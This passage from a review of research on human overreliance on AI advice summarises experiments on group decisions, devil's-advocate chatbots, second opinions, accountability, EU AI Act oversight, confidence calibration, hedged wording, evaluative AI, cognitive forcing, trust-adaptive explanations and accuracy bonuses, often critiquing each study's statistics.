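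Pooling votes probably doesn't explain the extra overreliance. If three people each follow wrong advice 53% of the time and vote independently, the majority will follow it about 55% of the time, well short of 68%. This calculation is rough because it treats all cases as equally hard. Based on the chat logs, another reason may be that some groups used COMPAS to settle arguments. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

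Groups did have one clear advantage, which was a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was about 2 points.

A second person did not help in an older experiment either. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on a simulated flight task. Six times, an automated aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments, which the students knew were always right. On average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than people working alone. The "co-pilots" in the pairs also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have left them little attention for monitoring.

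Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite in a small experiment with 46 students. The students solved logic puzzles alone or in teams of four, using puzzles and a simulated chatbot much like those in Cabitza and colleagues' experiment. Teams switched from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one less often than individuals did. Teams' final answers were right on 75% to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for individuals with the chatbot. The paper reports six teams, though its statistics imply seven, and both numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

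In Natali and colleagues' study, teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer cut their errors from 38 to 32 through that discussion. After seeing the answer and discussing it, they cut their errors to 19. Most of the improvement therefore came after they saw the answer, although the researchers credit discussion with most of the teams' success.

The two experiments on groups may have produced different results because their tasks differed. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but a group divided over a defendant has no way to check who is right and may rely on the machine's prediction, as Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability would suggest. Natali and colleagues also had everyone write down a private answer first, while the COMPAS groups saw the prediction from the start.

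There is less evidence from real teams. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have contributed to an algorithm's success, but the researchers could not compare teams with individuals directly.

### A devil's advocate in the chat

A devil's advocate argues against a favoured answer to test it. People often play the role unconvincingly, and some worry that the group will reject them for it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to GPT-3.5. Their 350 participants formed 120 groups and again judged the risk of reoffending. This time, the researchers had trained the prediction model without data on Black defendants with few previous offences. The model was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of cases involving those defendants.

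The researchers tried four versions of the devil's advocate. Two posted three short criticisms at the start, and the other two were interactive and took part in the discussion. In each pair, one version opposed the group's initial majority and the other opposed the AI's prediction. After each message, an interactive version checked whether the writer was analysing the case, then whether the writer supported the view it opposed. If both were true, it replied with a challenge.

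Only the interactive version that opposed the AI made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. This result was barely significant (p = 0.047) and could well be a fluke, since the experiment tested four versions. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. The improvement came mostly on the kinds of defendants the model had been trained on, so the experiment does not show that a devil's advocate exposes an AI's blind spots.

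The groups that did best, which had a devil's advocate, rated their own performance lowest. They also scored the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Some people lost patience when the devil's advocate repeated itself or kept asking about facts missing from the case file. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses tighter instructions for a hiring task, requiring the model to argue for a rival to the group's favourite applicant in at most 75 words without inventing facts.

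A devil's advocate may help people who already disagree with the group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the devil's advocate made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. Another felt the extra effort was pointless if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

### A second opinion

A second adviser can also draw attention to a possible error. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to classify 20 film reviews as positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another crowd worker's judgement of each review. The researchers chose these peers by their rate of agreement with the AI, which ranged from 30% in one set to 77% in another.

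Second opinions made people follow less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. When the second opinions came from the peers who agreed with the AI most, people followed wrong advice 12 percentage points less often and right advice 6 points less often. Accuracy did not change measurably, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller drop applied to more cases. With changes of this size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

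The second opinions were also not very accurate. The published agreement rates imply that the peers who agreed with the AI most often were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least often only 42%, which is worse than guessing. Even when one of the better peers contradicted the AI, the AI was right in 57% of cases. Participants probably made little effort to work out who was right, since half of them finished the task in under three minutes, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words.

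In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the same second opinions came from another AI. The stated source made no measurable difference, although people often say they prefer human advisers. In two of the four conditions with second opinions, people were less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's advice.

The third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. Just over a third of those who had the option used it. Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who asked for opinions from the more agreeable peers with matched people who did not have the option. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 61% for the others, and did not reject significantly more of its right advice. This result is promising, but the evidence is weak because people who choose to ask may be more careful in ways that the matching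 did not account for.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time. People used the advice to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. They were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the models largely agreed, people followed wrong advice more often. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

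If advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But Tsuchiya and Baba trained all their models on the same cases, so the models probably shared some mistakes, which would make adding more of them less useful. Chatbots could easily share mistakes too, which is a problem for someone who asks several and takes their agreement as confirmation.

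### Answerable for what?

Accountability means expecting to justify one's decisions to someone else. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation. In the best-known study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what people were accountable for in a simulated flight task. People accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability for other goals did not reduce these errors, so the benefit seems to depend on what people are accountable for.

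By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. This may be because pilots are used to answering for their decisions. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and those pilots may have been more conscientious in general.

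People may also feel that the machine has taken over some of the responsibility. In another student experiment in her NASA report, Skitka found that people who agreed that the automated aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66 among 39 people). They gave this answer after the task, so some may have been excusing errors they had already made.

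In the COMPAS experiment, Chiang and colleagues showed people the true outcomes and asked them to divide the credit or blame on a pie chart. After a correct decision, people who had decided alone kept about 55% of the credit and gave the AI the rest. Group members gave the AI a larger share relative to an equal split. After a wrong decision, working in a group did not significantly change how much people blamed themselves or the AI. These ratings concern people's own decisions, so they don't measure how a manager or a court would assign blame.

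### When following wrong advice is the safe choice

An employee who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong has made a visible personal mistake. One who follows it and turns out to be wrong can say that anyone would have done the same. If the employer accepts that excuse, following the AI is the safer choice for the employee even when it is probably wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, following it carries the lower expected penalty whenever:

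chance the AI is wrong × penalty for wrongly following < chance the AI is right × penalty for wrongly overriding

Suppose a loan officer faces a penalty three times as large for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it. Following the AI is then safer unless it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. An officer who thinks it is 70% likely to be wrong would still follow it, and most of those decisions would be mistakes. This would look like automation bias to an outside observer, but training the officer to spot errors would not help, because the officer already thinks the AI is probably wrong.

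This can happen without formal punishment. An employer who demands a written reason only when staff disagree with the AI makes it harder to disagree. The feedback lenders get can have a similar effect, because they find out when a loan they made against the AI's advice goes bad, but not when a borrower they rejected on its advice would have repaid.

Staff can also have the opposite incentive. Where managers treat following a faulty AI as negligence, staff may protect themselves by rejecting good advice. Holding people equally responsible for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice would remove the bias in either direction, but only if the employer can find out about both kinds of error.

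### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

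These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

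One objection is that a legal duty to oversee an AI does not give anyone the ability to do it. Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews supports this. Neither telling students that they must verify every automated instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen significantly reduced their errors. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that well-meaning people can even make an AI's decisions worse by intervening. A nominal overseer may also be blamed for errors they had no real chance of catching.

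Defenders of the law can reply that Article 14 requires more than having a person sign off on decisions. It mainly requires the provider to build a system that people can understand and override. A separate article requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Skitka's results also give some support to the clause on automation bias. Students who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

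Even so, the students who knew about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce their errors of omission. Flawed advice also lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study. Skitka's students could always check an instruction against instruments on the same screen that were never wrong, while a loan officer who doubts an AI's prediction has no comparable source to check.

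## Does showing uncertainty or evidence help people judge advice?

Designers can help people who doubt an AI's advice by having the system state how confident it is, in numbers or words, or show evidence for them to weigh themselves. In some experiments, these displays made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they often slowed people down or made them more likely to reject correct advice.

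### When 80% should mean 80%

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose someone working alone is right in 75% of cases, whether easy or hard, and so follows an AI only when its displayed confidence is above 75%. The AI gets 90 of 100 easy cases right and 60 of 100 hard ones.

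| AI | Confidence shown (easy, hard) | Answers the person follows | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well calibrated** | 90%, 60% | The 100 easy ones | 90 + 75 = 165 |
| **Overconfident** | 95%, 80% | All 200 | 90 + 60 = 150 |
| **Underconfident** | 70%, 40% | None | 75 + 75 = 150 |

The person would get 150 right without any AI, so either kind of miscalibration removes the benefit, even though the AI gives the same answers in all three rows. Someone who knew that the overconfident AI's answers marked 80% were right 60% of the time could follow only the answers marked 95% and get 165 right again.

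People may not notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants struggled to detect this mismatch and trusted a miscalibrated AI about as much as a well-calibrated one. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and made worse decisions in both cases.

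Good calibration is not enough either. If the AI in the example stated 75% for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 150 of its 200 answers are right, but the number would not help anyone decide which answers to follow. Researchers therefore use one measure for calibration and another for discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibration measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

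expected calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

For the overconfident AI, this is ½ × 5 + ½ × 20 = 12.5 percentage points. AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination. All three AIs in the table score 0.70 if ties count as half.

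### What models know and what readers think they know

Chatbots rarely show a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information this loses. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They measured a model's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Across the main experiments, 301 people read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

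The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only about 0.60. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%. Readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions, but that doesn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

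In a second set of experiments, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single line).

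The models also wrote versions that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if this wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where it happened to match and did not test a new group. In this simulation, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

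Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. In these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Like the novice birdwatchers who saw mismatched pictures, they had no better answer of their own. The physicians who saw a traffic light beside ChatGPT's recommendations did score higher, perhaps because they could rely on their medical knowledge instead.

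### "I'm not sure, but…"

A warning should be more useful if people can look for a better answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource, including web searches. Most participants also saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For some of these people, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", while others saw an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…".

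| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| **AI wrong** | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| **All questions** | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points and did not make people less accurate when the AI was right. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without AI did at least as well as any group that had it, probably because they searched the web more often. They reported searching for about 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

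The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong, but they still helped. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Occasional hedges may therefore have made people more careful in general.

Random hedges can also do harm. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. At those rates, adding an impersonal hedge to an answer helps only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. A chatbot that is usually right would do more harm than good by hedging everything, so it needs a way to identify its doubtful answers.

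Hedging has other drawbacks. People in the impersonal group spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on the others. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

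Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In the simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Many speakers would use the last two phrases interchangeably.

### A joke about a defendant

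A language model can also give the same reasons in a different tone. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested how this affects people's ratings, using 845 participants and three tasks. Participants rated how much they wanted to watch fictional films, how far they agreed with one side of a public controversy, or how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They rated each case three times, first without an explanation, then with a neutral one, and then with one in an assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. One humorous explanation described a 51-year-old defendant as "more into knitting than committing crimes".

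The tone of an explanation had a clear overall effect on decisions only in the task about controversies, where humorous explanations changed people's agreement differently from neutral, formal or authoritative ones. Tone did not measurably change how far people revised their ratings of defendants' risk, but it did affect their confidence in those ratings. Reactions also varied between groups. For example, older participants tended to raise their film ratings after a formal explanation and lower them after a romantic one.

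People had already rated every case twice before the tone changed, so they may have stuck to their earlier answers, and the experiment may understate the effect of tone. Okoso and colleagues also did not compare right advice with wrong advice, so their results are evidence that tone can sway opinions, but don't show whether any tone helps people judge advice.

### Source documents beside the verdict

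On Fok and Weld's account of verifiability, a source document should be more useful than a hedge, because people can use it to check a claim instead of only being warned to be careful. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested how people use such documents when an AI checks facts in *Show me the evidence* (2026). They showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it. The AI judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage.

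The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Its certainty was above 50% for half of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones. A third of participants saw an explanation of the verdict, a third an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third no explanation. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen, and then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

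People said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanation, 41.1% for the AI's verdict and 31.0% for its certainty. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the sources were web links, people clicked at least one link for only about a third of the answers. Putting the documents on the same screen probably made people more likely to read them, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

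Participants followed 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation made no measurable difference to either figure, but people who saw an explanation did seem to read less. Between 55% and 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of people who saw no explanation.

Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. It also doesn't show whether people would have judged each claim correctly. The researchers had planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the final version asked only whether to use the AI's verdict. Someone who rejected a right verdict was choosing to spend more time on the claim, not giving a wrong answer.

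The certainty figures were less helpful. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although both kinds were equally likely to be right in this set. The used-car buyers had reacted similarly when two verdicts agreed. The percentages were also easy to misread, because they measured how decisively the model favoured one verdict over the other, not its chance of being right. The AI called the windmill claim false with 31% certainty, which a reader could take to mean the claim was probably true.

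The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, so that people's existing opinions of them would not affect the results. Some participants tried to judge a document's reliability by its format and language, and especially by whether it contained statistics. This could mislead people outside the experiment, since unreliable sources can quote statistics too.

### Evidence without a verdict

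In the experiments so far, the system usually gave an answer and then information about it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. He argues that a system can rule out unlikely options and show the evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to consider, without recommending any of them. A doctor could ask about influenza, then about pneumonia, and compare the two. Miller expects this to take more effort, and intends it mainly for important decisions that people have time to think about.

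Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version that scores each piece of evidence:

weight of evidence for an option = log (how common the feature is when the option is right ÷ how common it is when the option is wrong)

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are well built, compared with 20% of other houses. Good construction is three times as common among expensive houses, so its weight in favour of "expensive" is log 3, or about 1.1. A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and one that is rarer among expensive houses has a negative weight. If the features are independent, the system can add their weights.

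In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI chose correctly for six of them. One group saw the AI's choice and the evidence about it, and another saw the same evidence without the choice. A third group, called the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the AI's choice.

| | AI's choice and evidence | Evidence only, choice hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
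|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the AI when it was wrong** | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| **Disagreed with the AI when it was right** | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| **Average time for the task** | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group agreed with the AI about 21 percentage points less often when it was wrong, and 7 points less often when it was right, than people who saw the AI's choice. They did not take measurably longer. Even if people got the price right every time they avoided the AI's mistake, they would choose correctly more often overall only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because with three prices to choose from, people could avoid the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.

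Le and colleagues also asked people how likely each price was and graded their answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The evaluative group averaged 0.267, compared with 0.290 for people who saw the AI's choice. But someone who gave every chosen answer a 50% likelihood would have scored 0.25, so even the evaluative group was too confident for how often it was right.

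A separate test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit from evaluative AI. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230 with evaluative AI, 0.200 without any AI and 0.173 with only a recommendation, though these differences could be due to chance. People took about 52 seconds per estimate with evaluative AI, compared with 41 seconds with only a recommendation or no AI.

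People in this version had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against, and only 63% looked at both sides every time. The evidence may also have been less useful because there were only two possible answers, so anything against one was in favour of the other. The AI's accuracy may also have contributed to the different results, since Kornowicz's AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to the point at which the gains and losses in the house experiment would cancel out. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their experiment doesn't show whether the evidence made people more accurate than they would have been alone.

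Evaluative AI also can't protect people from errors in the evidence. In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, the AI's evidence supported a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Hiding the AI's choice made no difference here, because the evidence came from the same model and favored the same wrong price. Source documents can be wrong too, but people may find something in them that the model missed or got wrong.

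## Do changes in how people decide reduce overreliance?

Designers can also change the steps people follow, what they earn or what they know about AI, without changing the display. Many of these changes lead people to follow wrong advice less often. Whether they improve decisions depends on how much right advice people reject as a result.

### Answer first, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions. In the first, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In the second, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds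 for its suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else. The table compares cognitive forcing with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

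| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Removed the AI's wrong ingredient** | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one to use.

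Overall accuracy barely changed, which may be because cognitive forcing helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. In the published averages, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people removed the correct ingredient in roughly 67% of cases with forcing, compared with 72% with the ordinary designs. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough, and the 5-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance.

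In the standard answer–advice–answer experiment, people also answer before they see the advice, so those who abandoned right answers were already using one form of cognitive forcing. Overreliance may be higher when advice is on the screen from the start.

### Who benefited, and what people liked

Buçinca and colleagues divided participants at the median score for need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). They conclude that forcing helped high scorers more, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got the whole replacement right in 11% of cases with forcing, up from 2% without it. The increase among low scorers, from 3% to about 6%, could be due to chance. But both groups improved significantly at the first step, removing the right ingredient, and by similar amounts (21 percentage points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers).

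The paper also reports that people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. But someone who trusts an AI is likely to follow its mistakes under any design, so this doesn't show that forcing itself made people dislike a design. In the direct comparison, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their wish to use the system often was not significantly lower (3.62 against 3.78). Only the high scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

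Frequent interruptions may also lose their effect. *Who Does What?* (2026) points to research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Hints instead of answers

A milder kind of forcing holds back part of the AI's output, so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced overreliance.

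Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar idea and its downside. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. One group received an "implicit answer", which guided them towards the AI's answer without stating it. Another saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice, and a third saw highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high.

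In both tasks, the implicit answers made people better at keeping their own answers when they should, but took much longer to process. In general, the three remedies reduced overreliance by reducing all reliance, including on advice that would have helped. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the admission questions. Because the tasks used just two questions and two jars, that exception could easily depend on the particular items.

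People's confidence also did not indicate when they were wrong. In some conditions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

### Adapting to a person's trust

A remedy that makes everyone more cautious does not help people who already reject too much advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore adapted the AI's behavior to each person's current trust in it. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

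Doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the adaptive system added a short argument for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added a counter-explanation with reasons the answer might be wrong. For example, the counter-explanation for a seven-year-old with suspected laryngitis supported that diagnosis but included the caveat that pain around the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

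When people's trust in the AI was low, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. In both cases, the combined rate of underreliance and overreliance fell, and final decisions became more accurate.

Always showing the same explanations worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting arguments made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see such arguments also see many misleading ones, which makes them distrust the good ones.

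Making laypeople wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance and improved their decisions when their trust was high. When their trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance. This makes sense because a pause gives people time to find a reason to doubt the advice but no reason to believe it.

In a final test, laypeople used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with or without both kinds of explanation. Each group had 30 people. The first two rows of the table cover cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

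| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice rejected, trust below 5** | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8** | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| **Accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8** | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Of the remedies tested here, this one has the best evidence of reducing both kinds of error, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The explanations could change people's later trust, so the moments of low or high trust in the two groups may not have involved comparable people or questions. Participants who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and the wait may account for part of the argument's effect.

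The method is also hard to use outside an experiment. It requires a trust rating after every case, and people's ratings depended on learning immediately whether the AI had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of each session instead, but their best estimate correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.51. None of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

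The system responded to how much people trusted it, without checking whether that level of trust was justified. If an AI is often wrong, an extra argument when people doubt it may talk them out of well-founded doubts. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that someone could use the same technique to manipulate people, and suggest telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

### Paying people to think for themselves

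People may follow an AI because thinking costs more than it earns. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational even for someone who knows they are more accurate than the AI. If the only aim is to get the most from each case, a person should accept the advice whenever:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

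The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the stakes are 6p and working out the answer takes 0.6p worth of effort. The last term is then 10 percentage points, so someone who would be right 80% of the time should still accept advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time. A bonus for solving the case independently and correctly can remove this incentive:

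bonus = cost of effort ÷ chance the person is right

Here the bonus is 0.6p ÷ 0.8, or 0.75p. In practice, an employer would have to estimate the effort and the person's accuracy, both of which vary from case to case.

The researchers tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph appeared with the AI's label and the AI's confidence in it. People could accept the label or move to a second screen and choose one of 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The flat-bonus group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had chosen the category themselves. The targeted-bonus group earned 3p, plus another 6p if they had chosen the category themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

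| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the label, AI usually better** | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| **Accepted the label, people usually better** | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Accuracy, AI usually better** | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| **Accuracy, people usually better** | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rose on the photographs where the AI was better, even though both bonuses reduced acceptance most there, which on its own would suggest severe underreliance. One likely reason is that people were still using the AI's advice. They had seen its label before choosing to solve the case themselves, so they could enter the same label on the second screen and collect the bonus. In the flat-bonus group, 45.4% of responses fitted this pattern, compared with 31.8% in the targeted-bonus group and 17.3% without a bonus.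 Some of these people may have reached the AI's answer independently, but others admitted doing it for the money. Clicks on "accept" therefore understate how much the AI influenced people.

The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or only 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report this gain as highly significant, with a t statistic of 5.04. This statistic compares a difference with the variation expected by chance, and an ordinary test with 60 people in each group would give about 0.5. The paper's method of weighting participants therefore probably made the result look more certain than it is. The gain of about 7 points where people were usually better is more promising, but at 0.25 standard deviations it could also be due to chance.

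The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They finished an average of 23.6 photographs, compared with 25.4 without a bonus, and reported a greater mental load. Their accuracy per photograph was slightly higher, but at the published accuracy rates they would get about 15 right answers in five minutes instead of 16.

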